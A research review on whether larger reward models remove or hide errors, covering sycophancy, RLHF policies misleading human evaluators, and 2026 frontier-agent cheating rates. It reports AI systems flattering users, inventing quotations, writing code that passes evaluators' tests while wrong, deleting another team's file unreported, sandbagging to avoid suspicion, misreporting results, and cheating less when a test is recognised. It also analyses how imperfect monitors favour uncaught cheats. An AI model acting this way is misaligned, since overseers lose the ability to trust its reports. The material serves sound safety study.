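The two Qwen3 models came from the same training pipeline, so the drop from 43% to 24% is probably due to size. The drop appeared in all four sets of questions, including school mathematics, where the rate fell from 60% to 25%. A larger reward model is therefore not always more sycophantic. But the two Llama models are the same size and differ by 27 points, compared with 19 for the Qwen3 models. The training data and methods may well matter more than a thirteenfold increase in parameters.

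Scaling is also more likely to help on these questions, because the reward model can identify the right answer and labelers could often check it. The theoretical argument concerns cases where labelers prefer the wrong answer, but the study did not measure which answers people would have preferred.

Two other studies found less evidence that larger reward models are less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues had a language model write 64 replies that agreed with each of a set of misleading prompts and 64 that corrected it. Three reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. However, the models came from different families and had different training data. The instructions used to produce the two kinds of reply may also have changed their style.

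*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same comparisons. The prompts expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy. On average, the reward models preferred responses that agreed with the opinion about as often as people did, which is what accurate learning of human preferences would produce, but they disagreed with people about many individual pairs of responses. The average combines all four models, so it can't show whether the larger ones were closer to people's choices.

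A preference for confidence also persists in recent reward models. All five models that Fein and colleagues tested preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer expressed with doubt. When they added doubt to correct answers, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The larger Qwen3 model was somewhat better at favoring confidence when the answer was right. The correlation between the confidence it preferred and correctness was 0.18, compared with 0.07 for the smaller model.

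### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In an early assessment, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of these changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

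Changing the mix of rewards can cause sycophancy even if each reward model stays the same. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal but 2 points higher on user feedback. If the main signal makes up 80% of the total reward, the honest reply scores 0.4 points higher overall, but at 60% the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher. A larger reward model trained on user ratings would predict them better and could make this problem worse.

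The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and chat performance, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. No test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was unlikely to expose a bias in those ratings.

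OpenAI monitored early use and feedback after the release, and by Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback in the update and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Short-term feedback can be misleading because users can like each reply and still come to dislike the model.

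### Better labels and what larger models already know

The muscle example also suggests how scale could help. Suppose experts prefer the correct reply 90% of the time, and their labels replace a share s of the original ones. The agreeing reply then wins 60% − 50% × s of comparisons. Once s exceeds 20%, it loses more often than it wins, and a reward model that fits the labels perfectly ranks the correct reply first. Optimization then amplifies the preference for the correct reply. A larger reward model might need fewer expert labels if it already encodes the fact that muscle can't turn into fat and only has to learn to score truth above agreement.

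There is direct evidence that reward models fail to use some of their knowledge. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 2's reward model an opening exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. With this addition, best-of-n consistently produced less sycophantic answers, although the reward model's parameters were unchanged. On the misconceptions, however, the improvement was modest, and the results fell far short of those from the ideal reward model. Fein and colleagues' experiment also points to unused knowledge, since every reward model switched to wrong answers on some questions it had just answered correctly.

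Both Qwen3 reward models learned from the partly vetted Skywork comparisons, so the drop between them may show what scale can do with better labels. But we would need a similar pair trained on unchecked labels to tell how much the vetting contributed.

Developers can also add comparisons in which the biased response loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for sycophancy and four other biases, including length and vagueness. The reward models' average disagreement with people's choices fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little effect on their general performance. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) did the opposite, planting a sycophantic phrase in the training data. On ordinary examples, a standard Bradley–Terry reward model was generally less accurate than models trained to resist such biases, especially when the phrase was common.

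Removing the bias after training is harder. Fein and colleagues identified a pattern associated with agreement in each reward model's internal activity and subtracted it. This worked fairly well for biases about length and expressions of doubt, but for sycophancy it also made the reward models less likely to support users who were right. Shapira and colleagues instead propose a penalty that applies only when the user is wrong. In the muscle example, subtracting 0.41 points from the agreeing reply would keep agreement at its original 20%. They have not tested the penalty in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false claims.

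Corrections can also target the policy. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) replaces the single reward with five, including rewards for factual correctness and resistance to pressure, and reports less sycophancy in all five models tested. Canale trained models to give the same answer whether or not the user had stated a view. At 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, 128 to 256 examples were usually enough to reduce agreement with the user to 55% or less, so larger models did not need more examples. Canale only measured choices between two answers, which are simpler than the advice people ask for in conversation.

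Replacing human labelers with language models does not necessarily help. The judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, preferred sycophantic responses about 75% to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. A judge's instructions also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with grading criteria that either emphasized or suppressed values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as empathy and social harmony. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the criteria emphasized these values.

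Better human labels require labelers who can find the truth. Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers without internet access to choose between sycophantic replies and corrections. The crowdworkers usually preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. For difficult questions, labelers may need expert knowledge or fact-checking tools.

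## Human evaluators misled after training on human approval

Labelers who can't tell whether an answer is correct reward answers that look correct, so training may make answers more convincing without making them more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking people to judge a policy's answers from before and after training. The evaluators approved more of the answers from after training, although the number of correct answers had barely increased.

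### Two tasks with known answers

In the first task, the policy received a passage and a question with two possible answers, chose one, and argued for it. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had established each correct answer. In the second task, the policy wrote programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had 34 tests on average.

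Both policies had 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues trained them by reinforcement learning with three rewards:

- For questions, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on earlier answers and arguments.
- Also for questions, a general reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.
- For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests of their own.

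Two groups of evaluators took part. The 35 who judged answers to questions were native English speakers with experience of reading tasks, and they had three minutes per question. The 10 who judged programs were students with Python experience, and they had ten minutes per program and could run it. Evaluators in both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

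### More approval without more correct answers

The table shows the changes from before to after training. The false positive rate covers only questions that the policy got wrong both times, so changes in which questions it failed don't affect the rate.

| Reward | Human approval | Wrong verdicts | False positive rate | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | about +11 points |
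| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | about +8 points |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | about +14 points |

The last column follows from the others. Approved answers are the correct ones, minus those that evaluators wrongly reject, plus the wrong ones they accept. Wrong verdicts are the wrongly rejected answers plus the wrongly accepted ones. Adding the two cancels the wrong rejections, so

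undetected error rate = (approval + wrong verdicts − correctness) / 2

The column holds correctness constant. Each point of improvement in correctness would lower the figure by half a point, but Wen and colleagues found that correctness barely rose. Detected errors therefore fell during training by about as much as undetected errors grew, which is displacement with people as the evaluators.

With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more mistakes when judging the trained policy, so a few gullible people can't explain the results. The evaluators didn't try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the policy's training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly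 more tests for them.

The evaluators also rated their confidence. After the model was trained, they accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence on the question-answering task, while on the programming task the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that the evaluators knew the programming problems were hard and hesitated to declare any program free of bugs.

These confidence figures are weak evidence of what the evaluators believed. Evaluators who claimed certainty about a program earned $9 if their verdict was right and $1 if it was wrong, while those who claimed 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong. An evaluator with a 50% chance of being right would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming certainty and $3 by claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues designed the payments to discourage "unsure" verdicts and warn against reading the answers as probabilities.

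### How the answers became more convincing

Before training, the policy's arguments for wrong answers often had noticeable flaws. In one case, the argument began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, these arguments were more consistent and their logical errors were less obvious.

Both versions invented evidence, but the trained policy's was more convincing. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained policy chose the wrong answer and supported it with invented quotations that named researchers and gave precise economic figures. The evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise found that people evaluating language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

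On programming tasks, incorrect programs from the initial policy typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some of the trained policy's incorrect programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The trained policy also used fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators struggled to follow the logic and had to rely on their tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The initial policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure let the evaluator find the mistake.

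The trained policy also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Avoiding these mistakes improves a program, but once training has selected for avoiding them, evaluators can infer less about the rest of the program from their absence.

### What the reward models could not see

A later review of the study's code, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), argues that flaws in the setup probably caused much of the effect.

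The most serious objection is that the reward models were given the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The original study's first author explained that human judges in earlier work had not seen the full text either. The original team adds in its reply that withholding the passages imitates people who have no time to check a long article. Chandna and colleagues respond that the earlier judges had other information to help them, and that the original team never mentions the restriction in its paper.

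The policy also had too little information, because during training it saw only about the first tenth of a typical passage. GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough to answer the question. In most cases the policy could only guess and then defend its guess. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. The original team replies that shortening inputs is common in reinforcement learning software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, though leading labs probably can.

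The two sides also disagree about whether the deception was unintended, as the paper claims. The original team says it deliberately used flawed rewards but never instructed or rewarded the policy to deceive people. This is a fair defense of an experiment on weak supervision, but it doesn't justify presenting the setup as standard RLHF, since a developer would normally try to give the reward model the text it needs.

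To test their objections, Chandna and colleagues repeated the question task with the general reward model. They first reproduced the original pattern: the proxy score rose while accuracy fell slightly. Then they gave the policy and the reward model the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the score rose. The missing text explains why the policy learned so little, and the decline in accuracy also depended on the model or the prompts.

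They did not repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know how convincing the remaining errors were. Before training, 51% of answers were wrong. If people accepted 46.7% of those, as in the original experiment, undetected errors made up about 24% of all answers. After training, only 28% of answers were wrong, so people would have to accept more than 85% of those for undetected errors to increase.

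The objections are weaker for programming. About 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. However, the reward was still based on running each program on real tests, and the critics, who did not retrain the programming policy, would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the result. The programming task is therefore the stronger evidence that training on what people check can increase the errors they miss.

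### Training on the correct answer

Wen and colleagues also trained policies by rewarding only correctness, which meant choosing the right option on questions and passing every test on programs. The evaluators then judged the policies' answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards.

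This comparison supports the view that scaling reward models removes overoptimization. Only the reward changed, and training on correct answers did not make policies better at misleading people. Mistakes in the reward apparently caused most of the harm, so a larger reward model that made fewer of them should leave fewer undetected errors.

Part of the improvement on questions came from worse arguments, which is one reason for caution. The reward ignored the explanations, which remained unconvincing, and evaluators often answered "unsure", which counted as not accepting the answer. The result on programs is more encouraging because the evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

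As with sycophancy, though, a larger reward model may get better at predicting people's approval without getting better at identifying correct answers. In the programming task, evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with the two-test reward (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49). The correlation with the reward was almost as high as the correlation between one evaluator and another (0.63).

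Wen and colleagues did not vary the size of the reward model, and the programming task had no learned reward model. The study shows that undetected errors can grow under optimization, but not whether reward model size affects how fast they grow. A human study that varied reward model size, which a later section describes, could answer this.

### Correct solutions that people cannot follow

Training a policy to give correct answers can also make its work harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a GPT-4-family model to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer, used several methods for each problem, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution judged them more slowly and less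 accurately. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, says the evaluators made nearly twice as many errors.

As with the stronger models in the mathematics experiments, undetected errors can still become less common if wrong solutions become rare enough. The reported results don't show whether this happened, because they don't separate wrong solutions that people accepted from correct ones they rejected.

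Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep solutions readable by adding a verifier, a smaller model trained to recognize correct solutions. They trained the policy to write solutions that the verifier scored highly. In a helpful role, the policy earned reward when these solutions were correct, and in a sneaky role when they were wrong. They then retrained the verifier on examples of both and repeated the process for several rounds. People judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those from before training and more often correct, though less often than after training for correct answers alone.

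Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to have a single flaw in otherwise sound work. People also became worse at spotting the errors, although Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot study behind this result potentially flawed. So even as a verifier gets harder to fool, the remaining errors can become harder for people to spot too. But the experiment can't show how often ordinary training would produce such errors, because training rewarded the policy for being wrong in the sneaky role.

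The researchers also varied the verifier's size. Verifiers with a hundredth of the policy's computing power withstood every attack after the first round, for as long as the researchers ran them. Several rounds later, some attacks still fooled verifiers with a thousandth of the policy's computing power. But a verifier as large as the policy did not become more robust from round to round, and the resulting solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Poor training settings could explain this failure. The main human tests compared rounds of training, so they can't show how verifier size affects the errors people miss.

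In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model solves the problem and another learns to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. This made solutions look clearer without lowering accuracy, but the study leaves testing with human readers to future work.

### More time, search tools and critiques

The time limit made the question task especially hard. Evaluators had three minutes, but most people need about 15 to read a 5,000-token passage (roughly 3,700 words). More time does not always help. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 paid freelancers about 20 minutes to research each of 48 questions online. The questions covered law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants first saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time.

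After their research, participants answered 74% of questions correctly, about as well as they would have done by accepting every GPT-4 answer. They had also become more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Participants who also received research suggestions written by GPT-4 scored 73%. Experts judged only about 40% of these suggestions likely to help.

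In an earlier experiment in the same paper, people saw arguments for both answers before they questioned a language model. Their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, but they did better when the model was wrong, which is the case that matters most for undetected errors. That comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

The kind of help evaluators get can matter more than the amount. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked factual claims written by Google's Gemini models, with help from an AI fact-checker. The study focused on 280 sentences the fact-checker was unsure about. When people saw only its search results and selected quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly and did not change significantly on those it had misjudged. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict,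 they were even more accurate where it was right, but significantly less accurate than unassisted people where it was wrong.

The benefit disappeared as the evaluators gained practice. Their average accuracy without assistance rose from 75.1% in the first round of the study to 82.7% in the last, which drew on the same pool of people. By then, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and adding the reasoning, verdict and confidence score lowered accuracy.

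Model-written critiques have shown more promise for code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to point out problems in programs, and these critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. But the critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with critics reported fewer of these and caught about as many real bugs as critics alone.

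Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, some of which were deliberately wrong ratings. They caught 44% of the wrong ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ones. Even when they disagreed with an AI rating, they often left their own ratings unchanged.

Software that examines the policy's internal activity might not catch the flaws that human evaluators miss. An earlier detector of this kind almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues tested a detector based on it, which did little better than guessing on programs from the policy trained on two easy tests.

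These results don't show whether assistance would have protected the evaluators in the original experiment. Critiques might well expose a program that passes only simple tests, and a search of the passage would expose invented quotations. But if developers then used the assisted verdicts as a training reward, they would be optimizing the policy against the person and the tool together. The policy could learn to produce errors that both miss, much as policies in the mathematics experiments learned to mislead automated judges. Researchers would have to measure error detection again after that training to find out.

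## Frontier models in 2026: less visible cheating and more attention to the grader

The newest commercial models seem to cheat much less than earlier ones. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, shows that agents built on the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models rarely take forbidden shortcuts. (An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line.) Either developers have largely fixed the problem, or the remaining cheating is harder to see.

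These results are about concealment and don't directly show how the size of a reward model matters. Developers train frontier models with many kinds of grader (any automated process that scores a model's work), including reward models, judges and software tests. They don't publish the graders' sizes.

### Cheating rates for 20 models

Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that the testers ran each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared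 store of software builds deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
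| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order among the leaders is uncertain, but the drop from Claude Opus 5 is probably real. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

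Rates from other tests are hard to compare with these. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published results for five slightly older models on hacking exercises. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, across 475 runs each. A rate near zero on one set of tasks is also not new, since an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had already scored 0% on the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, where the worst of 13 models cheated 13.9% of the time.

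The measured rate of cheating also depends on how hard testers look for it. An earlier audit of logs from Cybench, a set of security exercises, found cheating in 0.3% of them. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 security tasks, which found cheating in 37.1% of the successful runs under the baseline instructions. The audits covered different models and counted different things, so better detection explains only part of the gap. AISI reviews transcripts by hand, but even so it says only that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating went uncaught in its published capability results.

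### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model whose goal is to help users and a model whose goal is a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, published a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

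They change those beliefs by training the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy of the model reads that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy reads the reverse. The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how AI models behave, so the model can't simply imitate them. The researchers then give both copies the same tasks and calculate

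gap = logit(rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − logit(rate when the other party prefers it)

where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to cover both the grader's preference and the users' because a model that learns only the grader's may infer that users share it. The researchers avoid stating these preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognize a test. When they did state them in the prompt to GPT-5.5, the model treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code users wanted.

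To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

### A more reward-seeking model can look more honest

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preferred style as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

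Another test forced the model to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and finishing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with about 300 runs per figure.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second for the early checkpoint, and about 68 times as high for the late checkpoint.

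When the checkpoints believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late one broke fewer promises than the early one (9% against 24%). A developer who tested only situations in which both checkpoints believed this would conclude that training had made the model more trustworthy.

This increase is in how strongly the model's behavior follows its beliefs about the grader, not in how often it mentions the grader in its reasoning. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints both reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, so counting such passages would have shown almost no change.

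Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average shift in behavior toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The o3 checkpoints are much older than the models Gray Swan tested, and safety training might have reduced their reward-seeking. The documents may also have influenced the models in unintended ways. At the early checkpoint, for example, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer, probably because they mentioned honesty so often. Comparing the two copies partly corrects for this. So the study is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but it doesn't show how sensitive GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 is.

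### Why an imperfect monitor can favor what it misses

Suppose a developer adds a monitor that looks for cheating during training and penalizes what it finds. A cheat earns g more than honest work if the monitor misses it and P less if the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches that kind of cheat with probability q, cheating pays on average when

(1 − q) × g > q × P, or equivalently q < g / (g + P)

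With g = 1 and a penalty of P = 4, any cheat that the monitor catches less than 20% of the time is worth attempting. Raising the penalty to 19 lowers the threshold to 5%, but no penalty deters a cheat that the monitor never catches. These incentives apply even if the policy doesn't know that the monitor exists.

In the invented example below, the monitor catches 90% of runs in which an agent deletes failing tests, but only 5% of runs in which the agent misreports what its code does. No run contains both behaviors.

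| | Before training | After: misreporting unchanged | After: misreporting grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes tests | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Misreports its code | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Cheating the monitor records | 18.3% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Cheating the monitor misses | 6.8% | 4.9% | 19.1% |

Either way, the recorded rate falls by about 90%. In the last column, however, the monitor misses almost three times as much cheating as before. This is displacement, with the monitor as the evaluator. The recorded rates of 1.2% and 1.9% would be hard to tell apart in a test with a few hundred runs.

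This argument assumes that a policy learns about each kind of cheat separately. But language models often generalize, so a policy that loses reward for deleting tests might learn not to cheat at all. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat showed that harmful lessons can generalize, so helpful ones may well generalize too. A policy could also learn to avoid only what the monitor catches, and we can't tell from this argument which lesson it will learn.

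The argument also requires cheating to earn more reward than honest work, and g shrinks as models get better at their tasks, at least until developers give them harder ones. The policy must also happen to try the hidden cheat during training, or there is nothing to reinforce. Developers can also improve the monitor, or use it only to measure cheating. If they keep it out of the reward, training does not directly select for cheats that the monitor misses.

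### Better training or better recognition of tests

There is good reason to think the fall in cheating is at least partly real. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers have described efforts to detect and prevent reward hacking during training on coding tasks, and to reduce it in released models. The scenarios in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* are private, so developers can't have trained on them directly. In the controlled experiments on policy size, reward hacking rose in some cases and fell in others, so there is no general reason to expect more capable models to cheat more.

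Alternatively, models may avoid cheating only where they expect someone to check. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested this by taking a task that tempts models to cheat and adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. This lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

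These numbers give some support to both readings. Without the added sentence, Fable 5.2 still cheated less than Fable 5.1, though it may sometimes have guessed that it was in a test. Adding the sentence cut its cheating rate by a factor of about five. If Fable 5.2 recognized all of Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, and the same factor applied, its 4.1% would correspond to about 20% in situations it took to be real. That would be much less impressive, but still far below Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8%. The estimate is very rough because it relies on one task and a few days' work that peralice calls tentative.

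Some of the cheating that remains is also easy to miss. On a separate set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. When peralice skimmed the runs that the automatic grader had flagged, they at first looked like the grader's mistakes, because Fable 5.2's account of its work was plausible. On a closer look, peralice found that the model had reported numbers slightly different from those in its code, and that the difference mattered.

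Højmark and colleagues cite a more deliberate case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos. After gaining access to the correct answers without permission, the model submitted a worse solution on purpose because a perfect score might look suspicious. GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest cheating rate in the table, may have a related problem. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report that the model was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's own tests. Owen points out that the headline omits the comparison model, so this is weak evidence of a change.

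Warnings about penalties can change the form of cheating too. In Kouremetis's experiment, stricter instructions, which eventually included a threat of automatic failure, lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions toward probing the test infrastructure. Probing may have replaced some of the searching, or searching may have fallen more than probing did. Either would increase probing's share of the remaining cheating.

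However, models do not always weigh the risk of a penalty so carefully. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents could see their teammates' work. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, which is hard to explain if they cheat only where they expect to get away with it. Acceptance made copying more common, and 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, including agents of kinds that rarely cheated alone. Low cheating rates among agents working alone may therefore not carry over to teams.

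## Measurements that could tell removal from concealment

Suppose a developer optimizes a policy against a small reward model and 40% of the policy's answers are wrong. People accept 30% of those wrong answers as right, so undetected errors make up 12% of all answers (0.4 × 0.3) and detected errors make up 28%. With a large reward model, only 20% of the answers are wrong. The number of undetected errors then depends on what fraction of the wrong answers people accept.

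| Reward model | Wrong answers | Share of wrong answers accepted | Undetected errors | Detected errors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 30% | 12% | 28% | |
| Large | 20% | 30% | 6% | 14% | Removal |
| Large | 20% | 60% | 12% | 8% | Residue |
| Large | 20% | 80% | 16% | 4% | Displacement |

An answer key alone can't distinguish the last three rows, because the true error rate is 20% in each. Approval ratings would be misleading, because they are highest where there are the most hidden errors. If people accept every correct answer, they approve of 72% of answers with the small reward model and 86%, 92% or 96% with the large one.

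The average subtlety of the errors can mislead too. Suppose experts rate each error from 1 (obvious) to 5 (very subtle), and the errors people catch average 2 while those they miss average 4. With the small reward model, the overall average is 2.6. If people accept 45% of the large reward model's wrong answers, undetected errors fall from 12% to 9%, which is removal, but the average subtlety rises to 2.9 because the obvious errors have declined faster.

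With the large reward model, undetected errors increase only if people accept more than 60% (30% × 40/20) of the wrong answers. Researchers therefore need both the error rate and the acceptance rate for each size of reward model. Wen and colleagues measured both with human evaluators but did not vary the reward model's size, while Wang varied the judge's size but had no human evaluators. An experiment that measured both rates with human evaluators while varying the reward model's size could answer the question, at least for the tasks it covered.

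### Crossing reward models, policies and labels

The tasks need an answer key hidden from the policy, the reward model and the human labelers. Math problems and programming problems with hidden tests are obvious choices. Some advice questions also qualify, such as whether a fund that lost 50% and then gained 50% is back where it started.

Researchers would train reward models of at least three sizes, using the same pretrained family and the same comparisons. They would then optimize policies of at least two sizes against each reward model. If they enlarged the reward model and the policy together, they could not tell which one caused a change. Averaging over policies can hide opposite effects. If a larger reward model cuts undetected errors from 12% to 6% for a small policy but raises them from 12% to 16% for a large one, the average falls by one point.

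The next step is to repeat the experiment with different labels. One set could come from people who had three minutes per comparison, and another could contain the same comparisons with mistakes corrected from the answer key. If a larger reward model reduces undetected errors only with the corrected labels, size helps it learn from good labels but doesn't compensate for bad ones. A third set with several times as many hurried labels would show whether having more labels can make up for less careful labeling.

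Each policy also needs a control run in which it earns reward only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues found that this kind of training can make solutions harder for people to check, so the reward model isn't necessarily the cause of a rise in the acceptance of wrong answers. If researchers train the control for just as long, they can more confidently attribute the difference between the two runs to the reward model.

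Finally, researchers should count the types of error in the policy's answers before training. As in Wang's experiment, a policy can score better just by making more of the mistakes that its judge already accepted. The total undetected error rate is a sum over error types, in which each type contributes

share of answers with that error × share of those that people accept

The invented example below has two types and assumes that no answer contains both.

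| Error type | Accepted by people | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 20% | 30% of answers | 5% of answers |
| Overlooked condition | 70% | 10% of answers | 15% of answers |
| All undetected errors | | 13% of answers | 11.5% of answers |

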